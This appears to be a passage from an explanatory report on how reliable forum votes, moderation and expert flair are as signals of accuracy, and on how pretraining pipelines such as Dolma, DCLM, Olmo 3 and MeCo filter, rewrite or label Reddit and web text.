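Specialists can judge programming answers by a firmer standard, because they can check code against published rules. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues collected Java code for tasks such as encryption from answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They kept the snippets that appeared more than once in similar form and labeled them by hand as secure or insecure. Code counted as insecure if, for example, it used an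 encryption key that was too short or accepted any server's security certificate without checking it. Of the 1,429 answers, 644 (45 percent) were insecure.

In this sample, an answer's score gave practically no information about whether its code was secure. Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones an average of 5, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a great deal. A test that compares the ranks of all the scores found no significant difference (p = 0.97).

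Stack Overflow also lets the person who asked a question mark one answer as accepted. Of these answers, 536 had been accepted, and 45 percent of those were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The author's reputation, a running total of points earned mainly from upvotes, was a slightly better guide. Among answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, 34 percent were insecure. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier research in which scores, accepted marks and reputation nevertheless led users to adopt insecure code.

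Fischer and colleagues explain the result partly by what programmers can see. Someone whose program fails with a connection error can make the error disappear by switching off the certificate check. The program then runs, and nothing on the screen shows that an attacker could now intercept the connection. The asker is grateful, and other people with the same error upvote the answer.

Age is another reason, because older answers have had longer to collect votes, and some recommend methods that were respectable at the time. In 2011, one asker accepted an answer that used DES, an outdated cipher. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013.

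Such corrections are often missing, and a pipeline can easily lose those that exist. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets appeared in 32 answers, 13 of them accepted. One answer contained a warning, six had a comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had neither. Flattening the threads to answers alone would delete six of the seven warnings. It could also remove the reason to distrust a popular answer. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), a study of snippets that ended up in Android apps, found that insecure answers with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without one.

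### What else people vote for

Readers also upvote comments that amuse them. Risch and Krestel (2020), in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, analyzed 61 million comments on the website of the British newspaper *The Guardian* and found that jokes often received upvotes but seldom received replies. *ValueScope* (2024) compared r/askscience, a tightly moderated forum for science questions, with r/shittyaskscience, a joke community that mocks it. Voters in r/askscience preferred humorous comments more strongly, perhaps because a comment that is funny and still satisfies the moderators tends to be a good one.

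Agreement attracts votes too. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) scored Reddit comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and in some subreddits comments that rated higher on these qualities were about five times as likely to have a high score. On the *Guardian* site, Risch and Krestel found that the most upvoted political comments mentioned the Labour party more often, and the Conservatives less often, than the least upvoted ones. In a survey after the 2017 election, 73 percent of the site's readers said they had voted Labour and 8 percent Conservative. A factual claim that flatters a forum's majority can gain votes in the same way.

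A comment's score also depends on how many people see it, because most votes are positive. For *A Decade of News Forum Interactions*, Fraxanet, Gómez and colleagues (2025) collected 412 million votes from the forum of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, and 77 percent were upvotes. At that rate, every 100 votes add 54 points to a comment's score, so a comment with ten times as many readers as another will score much higher even if readers like both equally well.

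Early comments can have an advantage even without sorting by score. The *Guardian* lists comments in order of posting, and the earliest ones still received the most upvotes. Reddit adds a feedback loop, because it ranks replies to the same parent by score and by default displays only the top 200 comments in a thread. But being early doesn't help everywhere. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017) covers 582,000 comments from 11 subreddits. Later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/news and r/4chan, while earlier ones tended to score higher in the other seven.

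### Experiments with artificial votes

These patterns don't show how much votes themselves attract further votes, since a comment may collect upvotes early and late because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this with a randomized experiment on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name. According to MIT News, they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some comments received one artificial upvote, some one artificial downvote, and the rest served as a comparison. Because they assigned the votes at random, the comments in each group were equally good on average.

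The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it too, and the comment's final rating was 25 percent higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes to cancel the effect on the final rating. The herding appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". In a blog post, Taylor (2013) concluded that a high rating need not mean high quality.

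Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, described in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Over several months in 2013 and 2014, their program cast random votes on new posts and comments, then recorded the scores four days later and subtracted its own vote. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11 percent on average. It did not significantly raise the average score of comments, though some other statistical tests did detect a gain. A downvote cut the final score of comments by 37 percent and nearly halved their chance of a very high score.

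The two sites differed most in how they treated downvotes. One likely reason is that they ordered comments differently. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used showed comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where readers could see and defend it. On Reddit, a downvoted comment drops below others at the same level, and fewer people see it. A correct but unwelcome answer could disappear this way after one hostile vote.

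Among comments being selected by score, chance votes could easily explain why one has 5 points and another has 4, but an average effect of 11 or 25 percent is far too small to explain the gap between 5 points and 500.

### Readers' votes and editors' picks

Another way to test votes is to compare them with the choices of people whose job is to find good comments. Staff and volunteers at *Der Standard* pin a few comments to the top of some discussions. In *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) examined 1,511 discussions with pinned comments from September and October 2022. For each discussion, they compared the pinned comments with an equal number of the most upvoted ones, dividing the number of comments on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 59.5 percent. It fell to 54.8 percent when they ranked comments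 by score instead of upvotes alone.

This moderate agreement probably overstates how much taste editors and readers share. Readers see pinned comments first and so have more chances to upvote them, and editors may notice a comment because it already has votes. An earlier study of *The New York Times*, which Böwing and Gildersleve cite, found an overlap of only 17.2 percent.

Compared with readers, the editors at *Der Standard* also favored longer, more complex comments posted soon after the article. Readers favored short, simple comments that stayed close to the article's subject, and comments by people with many followers. Nobody checked whether either group's favorites were true, so the comparison shows only that votes and editorial judgment measure different things. If the qualifications and exceptions that make an answer accurate also make it longer, readers' preference for short comments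 would count against it.

### What moderators and communities add

Some communities have rules about evidence. According to *MoMoE* (2025), a study of automated moderation, r/AskHistorians bans speculation, anecdotes and joke-only comments, and requires users to cite every quotation. r/science requires evidence from anyone who dismisses an established finding. A comment that stays up under such rules has met a standard that voting doesn't impose.

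Another part of Xu and colleagues' study provides a little evidence that this helps. Experts compared highly upvoted human answers with answers by GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers 62 percent of the time across all fields, but in history, where the researchers used r/AskHistorians, they preferred the human answers 76 percent of the time. The history answers were also much longer than the rest, so the rules may not be the whole reason. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but here it is only a fixed baseline for comparing forums.

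A forum's rules don't always require accuracy. Under the rules of the two dermatology subreddits that Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues studied, members should report harmful advice, but "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported". A comment that stays up there is more likely to be sincere, but not necessarily correct. Community size made no visible difference to accuracy. Top comments scored 3.25 for accuracy in the subreddit with 1.5 million members and 3.32 in the one with 22,100.

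A community's voters may also reward comments for sounding accurate. Horne and colleagues compared r/worldnews, which has strict rules, with r/worldpolitics, which at the time explicitly allowed propaganda and fake news. In both, high-scoring comments sounded more objective and analytical than low-scoring ones. A program that used votes in r/worldpolitics to learn what accurate comments sound like could therefore learn to recognize an objective, analytical style, whether or not the comments were accurate.

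Moderators can also vouch for people. *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* describes r/askdocs, where moderators verify health professionals. In r/medical_advice, users prove their profession with a photograph of their work badge beside their handwritten username. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, counted 55,296 comments by medical professionals there, about one in ten, but did not check the advice. More than half of the professionals' comments came from nurses.

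Expert flair is plausible evidence of accuracy, but it is correlated with a comment's score. Horne and colleagues found that users with flair often wrote the top comment in a thread, although fewer than 6 percent of users had any. This was true even where users chose their own flair, which suggests that voters respond to the flair as well as to the answer. A pipeline that treats flair and score as independent evidence would count the flair twice.

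### The case for votes

Votes cost a forum almost nothing, but Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 per question, each of which took 15 to 30 minutes. At that price, one expert opinion on each of the 75 million comments in the *Der Standard* collection would cost about $245 million.

Votes also push irrelevant material down the page. In all 11 subreddits that Horne and colleagues studied, comments closer in subject to the original post scored higher, and no other feature was consistently linked to higher or lower scores across all of them. That should work against spam and stray replies. Fischer and colleagues mention a Stack Overflow user who pasted code without reading the question and received a score of −1.

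Votes should be most reliable when voters can test an answer themselves. Someone who follows advice about a frozen laptop soon knows whether it worked, and an accepted mark records that the asker was satisfied. The finding that accepted answers were no more secure than others doesn't contradict this, because a program with a security hole runs normally. An accepted answer may well be better than the others at making the program work. By the same reasoning, votes are least reliable on claims that readers can't check, such as whether a mole is harmless.

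### Reading a score in its place

The same score can be evidence for accuracy in one community and against it in another. The invented figures below show what a score of 40 points would mean for a comment in a large joke community and in a small technical one.

| | Joke community | Technical community |
|---|---|---|
| Total points of all comments in the thread | 8,000 | 50 |
| This comment's share of the points | 0.5% | 80% |
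| Share of all the community's comments that are accurate | 5% | 60% |
| Accurate comments that reach 40 points | 20% | 10% |
| Inaccurate comments that reach 40 points | 50% | 4% |
| Chance that a comment with at least 40 points is accurate | 2% | 79% |

The last row is calculated from the three above it, using the earlier formula for a sarcasm detector's precision with accurate comments in place of sarcastic ones. In the technical community, reaching 40 points multiplies the odds that a comment is accurate by 10/4, or 2.5. In the joke community it multiplies them by 20/50, or 0.4, because voters there reward absurdity. A pipeline that kept every comment above 40 points and dropped the community names would mix comments from both communities. By the same calculation, the accepted mark was of little use to programmers in judging security. Askers had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers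 and 37 percent of the insecure ones, so the mark multiplied the odds that an answer was secure by about 1.02.

Communities differ greatly in scale. A score of 40 would be exceptional in r/medical_advice, where Zhao and colleagues found an average post score of only 2, but unremarkable in a thread with thousands of votes. Larger audiences may also make scores less reliable. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) compared the Reddit scores of 400 pairs of images with the preferences of people playing a game. The scores matched the players' choices less often in larger subreddits, and more often when the gap between the two scores was wide. These were judgments of taste, so the result may not apply to factual claims.

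Upvote counts also need to be corrected for a comment's position in the thread. Risch and Krestel calculated each comment's share of the upvotes among the first ten comments under an article, then compared it with the average share for comments in the same position elsewhere. If third comments usually get 12 percent, one with 20 percent has done well for its position, even if the first comment has more votes. This removes much of the advantage of being early, but it requires the scores and order of the neighboring comments, which flattening often discards.

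The table below sets out what each signal on a forum page can contribute.

| Signal | What it predicts about sincerity | What it predicts about accuracy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony marker | A joke, if present; very little, if absent | A hint that the literal statement is false | Strong for sincerity, weak for accuracy |
| Joke community | Most posts are jokes | Most literal claims are unreliable | Clear from the rules, but without a measured rate |
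| Strict rules on evidence | Fewer jokes | Probably better answers | Weak: a few expert comparisons in history |
| Score | Little by itself | Slightly better answers on Reddit; nothing about code security | Moderate: one small Reddit test and one large code study |
| Accepted answer | Probably a serious answer | The asker was satisfied; nothing about code security | Good for Java security, weak elsewhere |
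| Early posting and high rank | Little | Little, because they partly reflect how many people saw the comment | Strong for the effect on votes, weak for accuracy |
| Parent and replies | Some help in spotting sarcasm | Replies may contain corrections, but many errors get none | Moderate for sincerity, weak for accuracy |
| Author's history or reputation | Considerable help in spotting sarcasm | Slightly more secure code from trusted users | Moderate for both |
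| Verified expert flair | Probably a serious answer | Plausibly better answers | Weak: studies counted votes and comments, not errors |

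## Turning threads into training text

Whether a model can use any of these signals depends on how a pipeline turns the thread into text. AI companies rarely describe that work. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account for Reddit. It describes the Dolma dataset, an open collection of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its OLMo language models. The dataset's Reddit portion has 377 million documents, averaging about 190 words, and makes up about 3 percent of the tokens.

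### Getting the data

Dolma's Reddit text comes from Pushshift, a project that collected submissions and comments through Reddit's API and published them as monthly files. In files like these, each comment is a record with labeled fields. The fields include text, date, subreddit and score, according to the documentation for textacy, a programming library that offers an archive of up to 1.5 billion comments from 2007 to 2015. Most of the signals are still present at this stage, but only as they were when the archivist copied the comment, so any later votes, edits and removals are missing.

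Reddit cut off API access for outside developers in 2023, and the original Pushshift archive has since gone offline. According to communitydata.science, a project called Arctic Shift now publishes both the old archive and new data.

Companies can also buy a feed of Reddit data from a supplier such as Socialgist, whose *Reddit 2025* lists the fields in its feed. These include the author's flair, profile description and karma (roughly the total of the votes on everything the author has posted). In its example of flair, a Londoner displays the name of their district, Shoreditch, in r/London. The same field could hold "Physician" in a medical subreddit or a joke somewhere else, so the buyer needs the subreddit's name to interpret it.

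The third source is saved web pages. Most of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages. A saved forum page usually shows the community name and the votes, but the pipeline has to separate them from the surrounding menus and buttons.

### Extracting text from a web page

Web pages are written in HTML, which tells the browser where to put each piece of text. Common Crawl also distributes plain-text versions, which list all the text on a page from top to bottom. Forum pages usually indent comments to show who is replying to whom. Without the indentation, readers can't tell whether a comment answers the one above it or the opening question. Usernames and scores remain at this stage as stray lines such as "8 points".

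Dolma's pipeline then removes paragraphs that recur on many pages. This step deletes about 70 percent of all paragraphs, mainly headers and navigation menus. A joke community's notice that its posts are satire would also recur on many pages, so this step could delete it too.

The next rule, as Soldaini and colleagues describe it in their main text, removes paragraphs that don't end in a punctuation mark. That would delete most lines containing a username, a score or a community name. It would also affect the irony marker "/s", which ends in a letter. If a commenter typed "/s" on a separate line, the rule would remove the marker and keep the sarcastic sentence above it. If the marker came at the end of the sentence, the rule would remove the whole paragraph.

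The same paper's datasheet describes a milder rule, which removes a page only if more than half of its lines lack final punctuation. This version keeps the marker whenever it keeps the page. Filtering by punctuation had support in tests on web text, where the punctuation rule alone led to better models than either of two longer sets of rules. Soldaini and colleagues report no separate result for forum pages.

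Another filter deletes individual sentences that a classifier rates as toxic. Replies to a dangerous joke are often rude, so the filter could delete a reader's warning that only an idiot would try it but keep the joke, which is polite.

### One comment or a whole thread

A pipeline that starts from records avoids these problems, but it has to choose a linearization, a rule for writing a branching thread as a sequence of text. Soldaini and colleagues compared three linearizations. The table also includes a fourth, which Meta used for its OPT model in 2022.

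| Linearization | What one document contains | What remains of the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Single comments | One submission or one comment | Nothing |
| Partial threads | Several comments as a dialogue, down to a maximum depth | Some parent comments, but not the opening submission |
| Full threads | The submission and all its comments, indented to show depth | The whole tree |
| Longest chain (OPT) | The longest chain of comments in the thread | One branch, without the competing answers |

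The longest-chain rule cut OPT's Reddit data by 66 percent. In the pizza thread, the glue comment and "Too much sauce, bro" appear to be separate answers to the same question. If so, the rule would keep at most one of them, depending on how long the chain of replies below each one was.

Soldaini and colleagues chose among the first three by training models with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 150 billion tokens. Single comments gave the best results, so Dolma treats every submission and comment as an independent document. A comment such as "Works every time" therefore reaches the model without the question or recipe it responded to.

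Soldaini and colleagues suspected that the artificial formatting needed to join comments had harmed training. In an appendix, they add that the more complex formats might also bring in undesirable content, such as short and repeated comments. If the formatting was the problem, a more natural layout might make whole threads useful. But the formats also differed in which comments they contained, so the experiment shows little about the value of context if the short comments caused the harm. They left the question to future work.

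Thread length may also have mattered, because the models could process only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. Even in the full-thread format, they would have processed a comment near the end of a long thread without the opening question. Larger models with longer contexts might make better use of threads, and Soldaini and colleagues warn that choices based on such small models may not carry over to bigger ones.

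The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. The eight tests were the two ARC sets, SciQ, OpenBookQA, BoolQ, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, which cover school science, yes-or-no questions about a passage, common sense and pronoun reference. Several test for correct facts, but none measures whether a model recognizes irony, repeats popular falsehoods or passes on a joke as advice. PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, is closest to the pizza question, but it is multiple-choice, so it can't show whether a model would suggest glue unprompted.

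The team also measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting a text. The test material included text from the anonymous forum 4chan and samples from the 100 subreddits with the most posts. Low perplexity on a joke community's posts would mean that the model had learned to predict the jokes, but not necessarily that it treated them as jokes.

The experiment thus supports using single comments to train small models, as judged by general benchmarks. It does not show that thread context is useless for judging sincerity, and none of the formats it compared included the subreddit's name or the score. The team also did not measure how much the Reddit text contributed to the finished corpus, and its experiments on mixing sources in different proportions left out Reddit because the data wasn't ready.

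### Votes as a filter

Developers were using Reddit votes to choose training text before Dolma. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in submissions with at least 3 karma. OpenAI treated the threshold as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, so a satirical article could qualify as easily as a news report. Users voted on the submission that linked to the page, so a witty title could also help a dull page qualify.

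The training data for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA included pages from Stack Exchange, the network that Stack Overflow belongs to, with the answers to each question sorted from the highest score to the lowest. This order preserves the answers' ranking but not their scores, so the text doesn't show whether the first answer had 3 points or 3,000.

A question-and-answer dataset documented in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models for Natural Language* (2021) uses the same order for answers from r/explainlikeimfive, r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. It stores each answer's score and subreddit in separate fields. It also replaces web addresses in the text with numbered placeholders and keeps the addresses in a list. Anyone who trains on the text alone can see that a historian cited something but can't tell whether it was an archive or a humor site.

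Dolma removes Reddit comments with a score below 3. Reddit starts each comment at one point, so a comment needs two net upvotes from other readers to pass. Soldaini and colleagues chose this rule because low scores are more common among deeply nested comments and content likely to provoke emotional arguments. These reasons concern how useful and civil the text is, not whether it is true. The same threshold applies to every subreddit, whatever its size.

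### Length, moderation and the blocklist

Dolma also filters Reddit posts by length, dropping comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000. The team set a lower minimum for submissions because they seemed better than comments in the samples they read, though the datasheet gives a minimum of 500 for both. The pipeline also discards posts deleted by their authors, removed by moderators, or labeled "over 18".

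The length rule probably removes more sarcasm than any other rule, though that wasn't its purpose. Most comments marked "/s" are brief retorts, and few reach 500 characters. Long, deadpan parodies of expert advice easily pass the rule. It therefore reduces the amount of sarcasm but favors the kind that outsiders find hardest to recognize.

Soldaini and colleagues also exclude 26,123 subreddits. They merged several lists of communities that Reddit had banned, then added every subreddit in which more than 10 percent of posts were marked as unsuitable for work. Joke communities are on the list only if they meet one of these criteria, and a clean, well-run one such as r/shittyaskscience meets neither. The list is public, and the records still include the subreddit's name when the filter runs, so a developer could add joke communities to the list.

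Soldaini and colleagues object in a footnote to the usual term "quality filter", because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". Dolma's Reddit rules are a small example of the problem, since a comment can pass all of them and still be false, insincere or both.

### Removing duplicates

Pipelines remove repeated text so that a model doesn't train repeatedly on the same passages. On Reddit, this also affects "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste into thread after thread for comic effect. Soldaini and colleagues name copypasta as one reason to remove duplicates. Removing the copies reduces a joke's influence on the model, but it also removes a clue that the text is a joke. Someone who has read the same solemn paragraph in ten unrelated threads knows that it is a running joke, but a model trained on a single copy lacks that evidence.

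The main text and the datasheet disagree here too. According to the main text, the pipeline compares whole Reddit documents, but according to the datasheet, it compares paragraphs, which Dolma defines as any text that ends in a line break. If it compares paragraphs, a "/s" on its own line would count as a repeated paragraph, and the pipeline could delete it from nearly every comment that had one.

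The choice of which copy of a web page to keep can matter. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's later models, whose pipeline keeps an arbitrary copy of identical documents and the most recently crawled copy of near-identical ones. The satirical article about eating rocks appeared on both a humor site and a geological software company's site. A pipeline that kept only the company's copy would leave the satire with a respectable web address. For forum threads, keeping the newest copy should usually help, because a later copy is more likely to reflect moderators' removals and include late corrections.

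### The glue comment under Dolma's rules

The pizza glue comment was about 11 years old in 2024, so it falls within the period Dolma covers, from 2005 to March 2023. The table shows the result of applying the Reddit rules in Dolma's main text to this comment and to the sensible answer above it, assuming the archived scores were close to those readers saw in 2024.

| Rule | Glue comment | "Too much sauce, bro" |
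|---|---|---|
| In English | Passes | Passes |
| At least 500 characters | **Fails**, with about 300 | **Fails**, with 19 |
| Score of at least 3 | Passes, with 8 | Almost certainly passes, as the top comment |
| Not deleted, removed or marked "over 18" | Passes, since it was still visible in 2024 | Passes, for the same reason |
| Subreddit not on the blocklist | Very probably passes, given the topic | Very probably passes |
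| No toxic language or personal details | Passes | Passes |
| Not a duplicate | Probably passes, since it became famous only in 2024 | Uncertain, since it is a short, common phrase |

Dolma's rules exclude the glue comment only because it is too short, and they exclude the better answer for the same reason. If the joke had been 200 characters longer, it would have entered the corpus as a separate document, without the thread's title, the username or the better answer.

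These rules also don't determine whether Dolma contains the joke, because they apply only to the Reddit records, and the web portion of the corpus has its own rules. If Common Crawl had saved the pizza thread as a web page, the 500-character minimum for comments would not have applied. The main length requirement for web pages is at least 50 words for the whole page, which even a short thread can meet.

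### Classifiers trained on forum answers

Newer pipelines often rate web pages with a classifier instead of relying only on fixed rules. An influential example comes from DCLM, a 2024 research project on choosing training text. DCLM trained a small classifier on well-received posts from r/explainlikeimfive and a collection of instructions with answers, most of them written by GPT-4, as examples of good text, and on ordinary web pages as the contrast. The classifier learned which words and short phrases distinguish the two groups, and DCLM kept the 10 percent of pages with the highest ratings.

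Votes and community thus help to choose the examples, but the classifier rates every other page on its wording alone. It favors pages that resemble a patient explanation. A parody of r/explainlikeimfive imitates such explanations, so a high rating is weak evidence that a page is sincere. The filter may well remove many short, snide jokes, which look nothing like the good examples. DCLM's developers judged the classifier by how well the resulting models did on general benchmarks, which don't measure how much of either kind of joke the filter removed.

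A classifier's ratings can also determine how often a model trains on a page. Ettinger and colleagues divide web pages into 24 topics and rank the pages within each topic by quality rating. They discard the lowest-rated 40 percent and repeat the best pages up to seven times. If a convincing parody received a top rating, the model could train on it seven times, but on a correct, awkwardly written answer only once or not at all.

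### Having a model rewrite the thread

Some pipelines no longer train on the original forum posts. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues created the Reddit-to-Flashcards dataset. They picked "academically-relevant" subreddits, paired submissions with comments, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn each pair into multiple-choice questions in one of seven formats. The questions went into midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that focuses on particular skills.

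In describing the dataset, Ettinger and colleagues don't explain how they judged whether a subreddit was academically relevant, and they mention no check for jokes or wrong answers. Choosing academic communities probably excludes most jokes, and it would exclude a thread about pizza. But selecting by subject alone could admit r/shittyaskscience, whose posts are full of scientific vocabulary. GPT-4o mini might have recognized many of those jokes and skipped or corrected them, but the researchers give no figures on how often it did.

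The effect was tested on benchmarks by comparing a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text with one trained on half web text and half flashcards.

| Test | Web text only | With Reddit flashcards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (multiple choice, science) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| GenQA (questions answered in free text) | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 |

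The gains were on multiple-choice tests, which have the same format as the flashcards, while scores for free-text answers and mathematics fell slightly, so practice with the format may explain part of the improvement. None of these tests would show whether any flashcards had been made from jokes.

Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for doubt. A forum comment may begin "not an expert, but this worked for me", and the next reply may disagree. The question has only one correct option, so the rewriting model has to drop the caveat or move it into the question. If the model treats a joke as a sincere comment, the absurd claim becomes the correct option, and the options marked wrong may be more sensible.

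Direct evidence on how rewriting changes tone and hedging is scarce. Ettinger and colleagues compared several kinds of rewriting, but only measured benchmark scores. Of nine ways to rewrite a mathematics dataset drawn from the Art of Problem Solving forums, the best was a light edit that improved clarity and formatting and kept all the original reasoning and thoughts. In a separate test of machine-rewritten web text, question-and-answer pairs helped, but four other styles, including distilled text and lists of knowledge, did worse than natural text. These results suggest that heavy condensing can lower a model's scores, though they don't show whether lost caveats were the reason.

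Rewritten text also takes on the style of the model that rewrites it. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated an earlier project with the same instructions and source text but a different model, the output had at least one and a half times as many tokens, which they attributed to the new model being "chattier". A change of style can also spoil a joke, as in the glue answer in AI Overviews, which kept the recipe but dropped the joke's phrase "unique flavor".

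### Selecting text and labeling it

A pipeline can use a signal to decide which text to keep, or it can include the signal in the training text. Dolma uses scores, moderators' removals and subreddit names for selection. It also stores each document's subreddit and thread ID as metadata, outside the training text. *Dataset Replication*, the guide to OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, describes similar metadata that lists the subreddits that linked to each web page. A developer could use that list to find pages that only joke communities had shared, but a model trained on the page text has no access to it.

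Suppose 1,000 comments pass a filter, 900 from a technical community where 60 percent are accurate and 100 from a joke community where 5 percent are. Together, 545 are accurate, and without labels the training text doesn't show which community each comment came from. Deleting the joke community raises the accurate share from 54.5 to 60 percent, but the model never learns what that community's jokes look like. Labeling each comment with its community leaves the share unchanged and may help the model learn that the two communities differ.

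A label's position also matters, because during pretraining a model predicts each token only from those before it. A "/s" comes after the joke, so even if it survives every filter, it can't affect how the model predicts the joke's words. It mainly teaches the model which sentences tend to end in "/s". A subreddit's name placed before the comment would be available to the model when predicting every word of the comment.

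## Adding source labels during pretraining

In metadata conditioning, researchers put information about a document in front of its text during pretraining. Most have used web addresses rather than community names, because nearly every page in a web crawl comes with an address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", which is the starting point for much of the later work.

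### How metadata conditioning works

In MeCo, the training text for a Wikipedia page starts with "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the page itself. The label is only the domain, the part of the address that names the website. The model receives the label as input but isn't trained to predict it.

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss, which adds up how much each token surprised the model. Without a label, the loss for one document is

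loss = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *P* is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier tokens. With a label *c*, it is

loss = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *c*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

Both sums cover only the document's own tokens. In early trials, Gao and colleagues also counted the label's tokens, and the models did slightly worse.

In the last tenth of training, called the cooldown, the documents have no labels, so that the model also works without them. In a run of 160 billion tokens, the model trains on 144 billion with labels and then 16 billion without. Nothing else about the training changes at the switch.

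Without a label, a model has to guess from the words where a text comes from. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a corpus with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, but it works equally well for two subreddits:

*P*(next token | text so far) = Σ *P*(next token | text so far, source) × *P*(source | text so far)

The sum runs over the possible sources. Suppose a comment begins "Mix in an eighth of a cup of", and given those words, there is a 20 percent chance that it comes from a joke community and an 80 percent chance that it comes from a cooking forum. Suppose "glue" comes next 30 percent of the time in the joke community and 0.1 percent of the time in the cooking forum. Without a label, a perfect predictor would give "glue" a probability of about 6 percent. With a label, it would give 30 percent for the joke community and 0.1 percent for the cooking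 forum.

Without a label, the belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context", as Castillo and colleagues put it, so a few Reddit-style sentences can lead the model to write like Reddit. However, the equation describes an ideal, and a real model may learn to ignore the label or use it only for style.

### Earlier kinds of labels

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model whose training documents began with "control codes" such as the domain they came from. Some of the codes named subreddits, according to Castillo and colleagues. Users could choose a code to get matching text. Gao and colleagues point out that methods before theirs did not prepare a model to work without its codes.

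Korbak and colleagues (2023) labeled text by quality instead of source. They used an automatic rater to judge how well each segment of training text matched human preferences, then marked the segment as good or bad. The bad text stayed in the corpus, but after training a user could ask for the good kind. They report that this reduced undesirable output with little loss in performance on other tasks. A forum pipeline could likewise keep jokes and label them.

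Khalifa and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could name the document its answer came from. They put an identifier after each document's text so that the model learned to predict the source from the content.

The work closest to the problem of mixed forums is an artificial test by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), summarized by Gao and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed invented biographies with unrelated junk text and tested how many biographical facts a model could recall. The model memorized more when a special token preceded each biography. They argued that the token helped the model identify the useful source, much as a web address might. But their corpus had only two sources, both synthetic, and one contained nothing worth learning, whereas real subreddits mix good answers with bad ones.

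### What MeCo gained

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on web pages from DCLM, the research corpus whose classifier was trained partly on r/explainlikeimfive. They tested each model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples before each question and no source label in the prompt. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

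| Training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| No labels, pages selected by a quality classifier | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| No labels, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Domain labels, then cooldown (MeCo) | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| Full addresses, then cooldown | 56.8 | 35.6 |
| Domains replaced by random codes, then cooldown | 56.7 | 37.9 |
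| Topics written by a model, then cooldown | 56.6 | 38.6 |
| Only the ending, such as "org", then cooldown | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Domain labels, no cooldown | 50.3 | 41.0 |

MeCo's average score equals that of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. When both are trained on the same amount of data, MeCo's average is one point higher than the standard model's. Most of this gain comes from a 5.2-point rise on the science benchmark OpenBookQA and the 3.3-point rise on TruthfulQA. The average gain on the other eight tests is about 0.2 points.

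Still, the overall average also rose in every other setting that Gao and colleagues tried. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. The 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points when trained on C4 and 0.8 when trained on RefinedWeb, two other web collections. Gains in all six settings are decent evidence of a small general benefit.

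The random codes, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", worked as well as the real domains, so the model did not need meaningful names. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents that belong together. A misleading forum name such as r/trees therefore need not be a problem during training, as long as every post from the community has the same label. Real names do have the advantage that people can type them into a prompt later.

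Topic labels also worked, which suggests that pages need not be grouped by website. Gao and colleagues had another language model describe each page in two or three words, such as "gaming forum". Writing these labels took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much computing as pretraining the model that used them.

The run without a cooldown shows how dependent a model can become on its labels. That model scored 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 64.8 for the standard model. Mixing 10 percent unlabeled text into the whole run prevented most of the drop and gave an average score of 56.4. Saving the unlabeled text for the end gave an average of 56.7.

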